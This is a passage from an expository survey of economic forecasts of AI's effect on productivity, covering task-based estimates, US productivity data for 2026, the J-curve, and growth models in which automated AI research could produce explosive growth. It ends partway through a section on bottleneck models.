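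Economists can start from the same ratings and reach very different estimates. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and found 40 percent of GDP exposed. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. Eloundou and colleagues scored these tasks 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, which put the whole group just below the cut-off. Arnon counted the tasks as 70 percent exposed.

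Acemoglu's figure for the share worth automating, 23 percent, has an even narrower basis. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that costs keep falling. If computing becomes 22 percent cheaper each year, as it had in recent years, about half of the exposed vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If it becomes 50 percent cheaper each year, about 80 percent would be. None of the three economists had comparable data for language models.

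Aghion and Bunel estimated the labour saving by averaging the results of three experiments, on programmers, professional writers and customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programming experiment, which had the largest gain, because its task was too narrowly defined.

Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. But they use a labour saving at the top of their plausible range (27 to 40 percent) and an exposure figure near the top of its range (18.5 to 68 percent). The midpoints of these ranges would give 0.43 points a year.

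Multiplying uncertain inputs also skews the forecast to the right. Suppose a forecaster cannot choose between the two papers and treats each of the first three inputs as a coin toss between Acemoglu's value and Aghion and Bunel's, with a labour share of 57 percent. The eight combinations give ten-year gains between 0.7 and 6.8 percent, with a median of 2.2 percent and a mean of 2.8. The highest gain requires the high value on all three tosses, which has a probability of one in eight. The forecast has no fat tail, because none of the inputs can exceed 100 percent.

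### The other estimates on one scale

Some economists forecast TFP and others forecast labour productivity, which rises more because firms add equipment as they become more productive. If capital's share of income is a third, labour productivity eventually rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP.

Arnon added an adoption timetable to Acemoglu's formula, basing it on how quickly workplaces took up personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, after which the contribution will shrink as firms run out of profitable new uses. TFP would be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

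After that, the lasting gain in annual growth is less than 0.04 percentage points. It comes from AI enlarging the sectors where productivity already grows fastest in Arnon's model. Economists at the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, warn of the opposite in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist. They say sectors with fast productivity growth have tended to shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall and their workers move elsewhere, which is known as the Baumol effect. If this applies to AI, the small lasting gain in Arnon's forecast could disappear.

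OECD economists' estimates for the United States are well above Acemoglu's. In spring 2025 they expected AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. Their G7 study, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, put the labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries where work is most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain, and at 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The top of the US range assumes that firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted mobile phones and that AI's abilities expand. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) built the US figure from 65 industries and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points of TFP.

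Goldman Sachs has been among the more optimistic forecasters since 2023, when its economists predicted that AI would add almost 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade once adoption is widespread. In 2025 they put the total gain at about 15 percent after full adoption, which is nearly the same forecast expressed as a total. BMO Economics reports two more estimates. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The AI developer Anthropic estimated 1.1 points for TFP and 1.8 for labour productivity in November 2025, then lowered the labour productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026.

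| Estimate for the United States | As published | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% TFP over ten years | 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points of TFP a year | 0.1 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 1.5% TFP by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD economists, spring 2025 | 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP a year | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| OECD economists, G7 study | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity a year | 0.3 to 0.9* |
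| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 0.9 points of TFP a year | Up to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% TFP over ten years | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 points of labour productivity a year | 0.7 to 0.8* |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | About 15% labour productivity at full adoption | 0.9* |

*Labour productivity divided by 1.5. The Goldman Sachs figure also assumes that full adoption takes ten years.

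Several of these nine forecasts use Acemoglu's formula, and many of the measured savings come from the same few experiments, so the forecasts are not independent evidence. A method that needs no ratings of tasks is more useful as a check. The economist Jonathan Haskel starts from past investment in software, research and other intangible assets, and from how much that investment contributed to growth. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* reports a central estimate of up to 1 percentage point a year of extra US labour productivity growth, or about 0.7 points of TFP growth, and about 0.3 points of labour productivity growth in Europe.

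### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the gain from AI with a given level of ability once firms have adopted it. It leaves out products and tasks that do not exist yet, as well as faster research, which could raise growth for much longer. Some economists allow for improvement in AI by changing the inputs over time. Arnon, for example, assumes that the average labour saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. This increase is a judgement about the future added to the measurements, and a forecaster could as easily have chosen 80 percent.

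*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the channels that matter most. This is a fair criticism of how widely people apply the result, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong for the savings it covers. Aghion and Bunel accept the point about research and say that their own figure may be a lower bound for that reason. They say it could also be too high, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out competitors who would have spread the gains.

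A second limitation is that the formula caps the possible gain. Even if AI could do every task, every use were profitable and the labour saving were 100 percent, a labour share of 57 percent would limit the TFP gain to 57 percent. That is 4.6 percent a year over ten years, after which the extra growth stops. Machines that did all human work for nothing would surely change the economy more than that. The cap exists because Hulten's theorem applies to small changes and treats each task's share of GDP as fixed. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share can grow if people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises, or shrink if they spend the savings on something else.

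Even with bold assumptions, this limit still partly applies. The MIT Stone Center also lists three scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, who use a similar formula. In the most extreme, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where it applies, and workers in those cases become more than twice as productive. TFP rises by 13.4 percent in six years, or 2.1 percentage points a year. Adding this to ordinary growth of 2 percent gives about 4 percent a year, or roughly 5 percent if firms expand their capital to match.

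Task-based methods therefore estimate a level effect. Aghion and Bunel state that the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. Task-based estimates can help place the centre of a ten-year forecast, but they contain almost no information about how much probability to give to growth above 5 percent.

Its great advantage is that it uses savings measured in experiments, which gave AI tools to some workers and not to others. Anyone who doubts an input can check the study behind it and replace the input with a better one, which is much harder with a forecast that depends on the abilities of future machines. The measured savings could still be too high. Acemoglu argues that early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear standard of success, and that the gains will be smaller in work where the right answer depends on context. Allowing for this lowers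 the ten-year gain to less than 0.53 percent.

The same experiments are also getting old, since most of those on Arnon's list tested early chatbots and coding assistants, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot, which helped a person with one step at a time. Agents that finish a day's work alone could save far more than 27 or 40 percent of the labour in a task, and could do tasks that raters in 2023 thought AI couldn't. The labour saved per task and the share of tasks AI can do are therefore the inputs that most need new measurements, and they already account for most of the disagreement.

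### The US economy in 2026

By 2026 economists could also look for AI's effects in official statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper for the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank. The paper appeared in November, but they did most of the analysis in June.

AI's clearest effect appears in investment. Spending on data centre buildings, and on the chips and other equipment inside them, has climbed sharply. Imported chips add to investment but not to US output, so GDP rises by less than the spending. Adoption is growing quickly among consumers and firms, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

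AI has so far raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs to data centres. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the labour market were small and mixed, with some evidence of harm or change for early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

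They also judged that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of this to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and persistent gains eventually, because AI has the features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to other inventions and keeps improving.

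Productivity has continued to grow quickly since they finished their analysis. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the whole year. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so the recent pace is a return to normal after a slow period.

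If AI had caused the whole 0.8-point acceleration, its effect would already exceed most of the forecasts above. The timing makes that unlikely. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates as the pandemic ended, which could explain the start of the acceleration. AI may have begun to contribute later.

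Comparisons between industries are a better test, because AI should help most where firms use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But a few industries produced most of the national pickup, and adoption explained little of it. Syverson also found a positive relationship across sectors, but it was too weak to rule out chance. This is largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern is risky with so few to compare.

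Others read the figures more favourably. The economist Alex Imas had seen no sign of AI in aggregate productivity, but in March 2026 he wrote that a large upward revision had changed that (Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its revisions early that year by lowering its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, while leaving estimated output unchanged. We would expect this if AI let firms do the same work with fewer people, but also if firms had become more efficient for any other reason.

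The revisions show how hard it is to test the modest forecasts at this stage. Together with a strong final quarter of 2025, they raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, that 0.2-point increase adds up to about 1 percent of productivity, roughly what Acemoglu's estimate implies for a decade. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 went from 3.6 to 4.9 percent within about a month, while Arnon's forecast for 2027 is 0.09 points. With data this noisy, economists cannot yet distinguish a forecast of 0.07 points a year from one of 0.15, and they would need several years to distinguish either from 0.7.

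### The productivity J-curve

Productivity figures could also miss gains that have already begun. Syverson, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, developed the idea of a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it by more than the true gain. To use AI well, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and often reorganise departments. These are investments, since they cost money now and raise output later, but accountants mostly record them as ordinary expenses.

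A hypothetical firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI, so recorded output falls to 95 units and recorded productivity falls by 5 percent. If the five workers had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output and recorded no fall. Later all 100 workers return to production, and the new procedures let them make 108 units. Recorded productivity is now 14 percent above its low point and 8 percent above where it began. Part of that 8 percent is a return on the earlier investment, but statisticians credit it to productivity because they didn't count the procedures as capital.

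Syverson and colleagues found that, for earlier technologies, measured productivity could understate actual productivity for well over a decade, and that the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent of productivity. Slow measured growth as AI spreads would therefore not prove that AI was failing. But the same argument could excuse almost any disappointing decade, so it needs to yield predictions that could turn out wrong.

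If AI is producing gains that the statistics don't capture, firms must also be making investments that the statistics don't capture, and these should be visible in training budgets, consultants' fees and the hours that staff spend on reorganisation. If firms are doing little of this, the unmeasured gains are small too. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow. In firms that use AI only for occasional drafting and searching, a small measured gain may be accurate.

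Economists can also recalculate productivity growth, counting estimated spending on training and reorganisation as output. If growth then looks clearly faster, the J-curve explains the shortfall, and if it barely changes, the gains are missing. Another test is to compare early and late adopters. Under the J-curve, productivity should fall and recover first at the firms that reorganised first, whereas a technology with no real benefit would leave them with the costs and no recovery. Finally, once spending on reorganisation levels off, the returns on past spending should outweigh the cost of new spending, and measured productivity should rise. Several years without such a rise would be strong evidence against the J-curve.

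Firms' own reports are weaker evidence. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed. This could be because the accounts miss real improvements or because executives overrate a tool they have just paid for. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, expects businesses to be eager to announce that their AI investments are succeeding. They would also have reason to announce this too early.

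In the executive survey, the reported gains from AI came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings, so if the executives are right, it misses most of these firms' gains so far.

US data do not yet show the dip at the start of a J-curve, because measured productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s. If unrecorded investment in AI is already large, true productivity growth must be higher than the official 2.3 percent. The later part of the curve could instead lead forecasters to overestimate growth. If measured productivity surges in the 2030s, some of the surge would be a delayed return on today's spending. Anyone who projected it forward would repeat the mistake that professional forecasters made in 2004, at the end of the computer boom.

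## Growth models in which automation leads to explosive growth

Task-based estimates treat AI as a one-time saving on existing work. Growth models can also include feedback, in which machines build more machines or design better ones, so each gain in output helps to produce another. In some of these models, growth then keeps speeding up. Whether it does depends mostly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much of the work of finding them can be automated.

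### Ideas that get harder to find

Long-run growth in income per person comes mainly from new ideas, but research has diminishing returns. Technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant pace for more than a century, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously.

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured diminishing returns to research in 2020 by comparing growth in research effort with growth in technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the results in their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Across the whole economy, research effort has to grow by about 3 percent for every 1 percent that technology improves, or progress slows. Growth models often call this ratio b. With b at about 3, an economy whose TFP rises by 1 percent a year must double its research effort about every 23 years to keep up that pace. Returns have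 been far higher in chip research. The efficiency of semiconductors doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast, so b was about 0.2.

Higher output stopped increasing the number of human researchers once birth rates fell, but it still lets firms build more machines. If those machines can replace workers or researchers, they restore the feedback loop that population growth once provided.

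### When a feedback loop explodes

One equation covers the possible outcomes. Let S be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that it improves at the speed

dS/dt = S^(1−b).

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−b). Roodman fitted the same rule to world output, with his B equal to −b. Growth slows if b is positive, is exponential if b is zero and explodes if b is negative.

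With a fixed number of human researchers, b measures only diminishing returns, and progress slows. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S. If twice the effort produces progress twice as fast, this multiplies the right-hand side by S and so reduces b by one. A field with a b of 1.5 under human research would have a b of 0.5 after automation, and its progress would still slow. In a field that started at 0.5, b would fall to −0.5 and growth would become explosive.

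The table compares three technologies that all start at a level of 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year.

| | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 10 years | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Level after 15 years | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Level after 19 years | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Level after 20 years | infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Growth rate after 10 years | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |

After ten years the explosive case is less than twice as high as the slowing one, and most of the difference comes at the very end. The sign of b also doesn't determine when the singularity would occur. If b is −0.01, it would be 1,000 years away.

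### Automating production

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Fully automating the production of goods and services is enough to cause the first kind, even if people still do all the research.

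Today, extra machines run into a shortage of people to work with them, so each adds less than the one before. If machines could do every job, that shortage would end and output would be proportional to the number of machines:

Y = A × K

where K is the stock of machines and A is what each one produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

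growth of Y = growth of A + s × A − δ.

Suppose that each machine initially produces 60 percent of its value in a year, people invest half of output, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and A improves by 2 percent a year. Output initially grows by 22 percent a year. After ten years, each machine produces more, which raises the growth rate to about 29 percent. After 35 years, A has doubled and output grows by 52 percent a year.

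Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions saving does not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, although people might choose to save less as they get richer. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, while wages may rise or fall. They add that full automation does not require a breakthrough, because as long as some machine could do a worker's job at some cost, rising wages will eventually make that machine worth building.

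Natural resources could limit growth even under full automation, since machines cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek respond that resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5 percent after full automation, machines would receive the other 95 percent, and output would grow at a constant rate, equal to TFP growth divided by 0.05, instead of accelerating. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, output would grow by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital receives a third of income and the workforce is constant.

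The calculation assumes that resources remain fairly easy to economise on. If they are harder to replace, their share of income will rise as machines become plentiful, and resources will eventually limit output. Trammell and Korinek expect that limit to be distant, partly because humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

### Automating research

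Automating research could cause the more extreme explosion, but only if returns to research are high enough. Suppose that machines do all the research while production still needs people. In the example used by Aghion and colleagues, technology then improves at the speed

dA/dt = K × A^φ

where φ measures how past discoveries affect new research. Because the stock of machines grows with technology, the right-hand side behaves like A^(1+φ), and A becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero. That is the same as requiring b to be below 1. The whole-economy figure of about 3 fails by a wide margin.

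In that case long-run growth still depends on population. By Trammell and Korinek's formulas, a population that grows by 1 percent a year supports technology growth of 0.33 percent a year with human researchers and 0.5 percent with automated ones.

Growth could be far faster during the transition to an automated economy than after it. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly equal to the number of human researchers in the world. Trammell and Korinek note that this stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months. If it kept doing so for five years and a tenth of it went to research, virtual researchers would outnumber today's human researchers by about six to one. This surge in research might fade, but it could first produce the machines that automate everything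 else.

It's also uncertain whether returns measured on human researchers apply to AI. Hiring more people adds separate brains that exchange information slowly, while a laboratory could spend more on a single large AI system. It could also copy the AI that does the best research. As countries expanded research, they seem to have hired less able people, which makes returns look lower than they are. One study that corrects for this estimates b at about 1.7 instead of 3, which is still too high for an explosion.

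Other factors could slow growth. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra researchers may eventually add almost nothing. Research may need information that only real economic activity generates. Companies might also invest less if new inventions kept arriving before they could profit from the previous ones.

Automating production makes the requirement for research much easier to meet, because higher output then pays for machines without a shortage of workers holding them back. If capital receives a share α of income in production and machines do a share ξ of research, Trammell and Korinek's condition for output to become infinite at a finite date is

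ξ / (1−α) > b.

With α at 0.4 and b at 3.1, automating all research brings the left-hand side to only 1.7, below the 3.1 needed for explosive growth. If machines do all the production and natural resources receive 5 percent of income, α is 0.95, and automating 16 percent of research is enough.

### A condition for the whole economy

AI laboratories will probably automate some kinds of work long before others, and AI research itself may come early. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore model several kinds of research that help one another. In their baseline, growth is explosive if

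fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1−a) × bA) > 1.

AI has automated a share fY of human work in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research on all other technology. The parameters bS, bH and bA measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research and are about 1, 0.2 and 3.1 respectively. Before the new automation, capital's share of income is a and labour's share is 1−a, here 0.6.

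The condition compares one round of the feedback loop with the next. Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. That supply depends on the number of chips, the efficiency of each chip and the efficiency of the software.

- In software research, effort rises by fS percent, which eventually improves software by fS/bS percent.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives chips that are fH/bH percent more efficient.
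- In producing goods and services, the extra AI labour raises output by fY percent once investment has caught up, and the higher output pays for that many more chips.
- In other research, general technology improves by fA/bA percent. Output rises by more than that, because firms also invest more, so the result is divided by labour's share.

The four effects add up to the further rise in AI labour. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and their total is finite.

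| Work | Sum if AI automates all of it | All software research, 5% elsewhere, bS = 1 | Same automation, bS = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 7.54 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

The thresholds are so low because the second column totals 7.54. Automating about 13 percent of the work in each of the four areas brings the sum to 1. If AI automates only software and hardware research, 17 percent of each is enough, or 20 percent if it automates only hardware research.

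These thresholds depend heavily on the figure for chips, which makes up two thirds of the total. If bH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 28 percent. Trammell and Korinek point out that the high measured returns to chip research are based on the assumption that the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. If chipmakers relied on better optics, materials and software from other industries, their own research produced less of the improvement in chips.

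Complete automation of software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, seems closer to what AI laboratories are trying to achieve. It gives a sum of 1.33 and produces a singularity within six years in a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI. Automating software research alone would bring the sum to exactly 1, so the singularity depends on the small amount of automation elsewhere.

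If bS is 2 instead of 1, the same automation gives 0.83 and growth does not explode. AI would still speed up progress a great deal, because the rounds would add up to almost six times the initial improvement, but growth would not keep accelerating without further automation. With the other numbers unchanged, the dividing line is a bS of about 1.5, and nobody has measured bS precisely enough to know which side it is on. This sensitivity is one reason the combined forecast has such a wide spread.

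### Measuring the returns to software research

Economists estimate the returns to software research, 1/bS, by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that AI efficiency has grown by about 150 percent a year and the staff of AI laboratories by about 136 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the ratio is 1.07. Doubling research effort would then slightly more than double efficiency, so software research could just about sustain its own acceleration.

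Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and by Ho and Whitfill for both language models and computer vision. The last column below shows the result of putting each estimate into the condition, assuming all software research and 5 percent of other work are automated.

| Estimate | Returns, 1/bS (95% range) | Sum in the condition |
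|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, AI models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.40 (0.78–2.85) |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.53 (0.73–3.93) |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.16 (0.86–1.45) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 2.22 (1.40–3.54) |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.59 (1.06–2.42) |

All five central estimates imply explosive growth, which supports the argument, but three of the five ranges extend below 1. Software progress and research effort are also hard to observe, which weakens all five studies in ways their ranges may not reflect.

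*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists several estimates of how fast software progress reduces the computing power needed for a given result. One estimate is a factor of 3 per year, and another, which covers every stage of building a model, is a factor of 10. A third covers only the first stage of training and finds a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. If research effort triples each year, as the paper assumes, these figures imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1. In the case above, the lowest return would rule out an explosion and the highest would make one easily possible.

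Research effort is just as hard to measure. Headcounts include staff who do no research and omit the computing power that researchers use for experiments and, increasingly, to run AI assistants. A proper measure would weight each input by its share of spending, but the laboratories do not publish those shares. The mix of inputs is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Estimates of the returns to research from years when people did nearly all of it may not hold after such a change.

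### How strong the loop is now

Full automation of software research is a supposition about the future. Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI's current help to researchers is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They multiplied three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the rise in research effort that comes from a more capable AI model
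- the rise in capability that comes from more efficient software, which they put at 6.5.

They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The product exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was probably too high.

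At 9 percent per point, the product is about 0.6. A software improvement would lead to a second one 60 percent as large, then a third 36 percent as large, and so on, totaling 2.5 times the original. On this evidence, the loop already amplifies progress but does not sustain it. But the gain per point has been rising, so the average since early 2025 could understate the loop's present strength. A product below 1 today also does not conflict with the forecast of Davidson and colleagues, who asked what would happen once AI could do all software research without people.

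### Limits on computing power and data

In the baseline condition, more efficient software raises research effort just as more chips would. That is reasonable for the computing power that runs AI researchers, but laboratories also need chips to test ideas and train new models. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest.

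Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips does not speed up research if every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. If researchers can save on experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, a shortage of chips matters much less. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which case is closer to the truth by looking at how AI laboratories responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips. Their results were inconclusive, with possible values ranging from one extreme to the other.

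The chips needed for training could be an even harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly the largest models. In their extreme example, T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. An AI's capability equals T × A while A is below T, and T × T after that. Once A reaches T, automated research could improve A tenfold without raising capability until companies built more data centres. A shortage of good data could have a similar effect.

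Davidson and colleagues model how higher output can pay for more chips, but data centres take time to build and need public consent. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time. Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

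For example, suppose that a technology's level starts at 1 and rises at a speed equal to the square of that level. In continuous time, the level becomes infinite after one year. If the improvement arrives in yearly steps instead, the level reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. Its growth rate rises every year, but it never becomes infinite.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, the same researchers will run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. But if no doubling could take less than three months, growth would settle at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold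 annual increase.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability in reality. A simulated singularity within six years therefore means that growth accelerates until it reaches a limit that the model leaves out. That limit could come late enough to allow an enormous expansion. It is likely to come sooner for chips and robots than for software, because building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

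### Work that only people can do

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds also depend on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. In their baseline, the elasticity of substitution is one, so an automated task keeps the same share of total costs however cheap it becomes. Automating 5 percent of production therefore keeps adding to growth indefinitely.

If the elasticity is below one, the share of costs that goes to automated tasks shrinks as machines become plentiful, and output depends increasingly on the tasks that still need people. A fixed amount of automation then contributes less and less. In the case with a sum of 1.33, the contributions from 5 percent automation would gradually disappear, and the sum would fall to the 1 contributed by software research, which is exactly at the boundary.

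Davidson and colleagues extended their model to include such bottlenecks and found that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. In Trammell and Korinek's task model, each time the share of tasks that need people halves, the same workers can give twice as much time to each remaining task, so rapid automation can relieve the bottleneck before it stops growth. Economists can use calibrated weak-link models to estimate how severe bottlenecks are in practice.

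Tadepalli calculated how fast the automation of AI research must proceed to cause explosive growth. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do while the share of research that only people can do shrinks. Efficiency gains alone leave people as the bottleneck, and extending AI to more tasks without those gains spreads the same computing power more thinly.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, a value Tadepalli took from an existing model of AI automation, the human-only share of research has to shrink by about 28 percent a year. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, it has to shrink by about 58 percent a year.

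Tadepalli estimates the actual pace at about 69 percent a year, enough to pass either test. The estimate relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46 percent of the growth to better software and used the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's tasks to infer how much research each doubling automates. This method could overstate the amount automated, because real research probably includes more vague and hard-to-check work than the test tasks do.

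When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth is the most important input to measure. No simulation exploded when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, while 85 percent did when it was in the fastest fifth. Those results assume a fixed stock of chips and leave out the limits on experiments and training.

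Even if AI research accelerates in this way, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere. A laboratory can check within hours whether a change makes a program faster, so AI can practise on such problems repeatedly. Checking whether a plan for reorganising a hospital is good is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely that narrow abilities will accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier work. Narrow abilities might lead to broader ones, for instance if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Until then, AI research could speed up dramatically while GDP growth barely changed.

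## Growth models in which bottlenecks slow the gains

A builder with free architectural drawings still needs land, a permit and people to lay the bricks. Economists call such essential but slow-improving tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. In models that include them, growth accelerates much more slowly than in the feedback models above, even if machines become extremely good at most work.

The idea goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Charles Jones recounts, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, that the shuttle took off in record cold, which made its rubber seals (the O-rings) brittle. The failure of this one cheap part destroyed the shuttle, however good the other parts were.

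### Why infinite output of some tasks is not enough

The elasticity of substitution, written s here, measures how much the mix of tasks changes when their relative prices change. Suppose one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another. If s is 0.3, firms use only about 3 percent more of the cheaper task relative to the other, so its share of total spending falls. The share stays the same if s is 1, as in the baseline of Davidson and colleagues, and rises if s is above 1.

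Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build their growth model on a production function with s below one. For two groups of tasks it is

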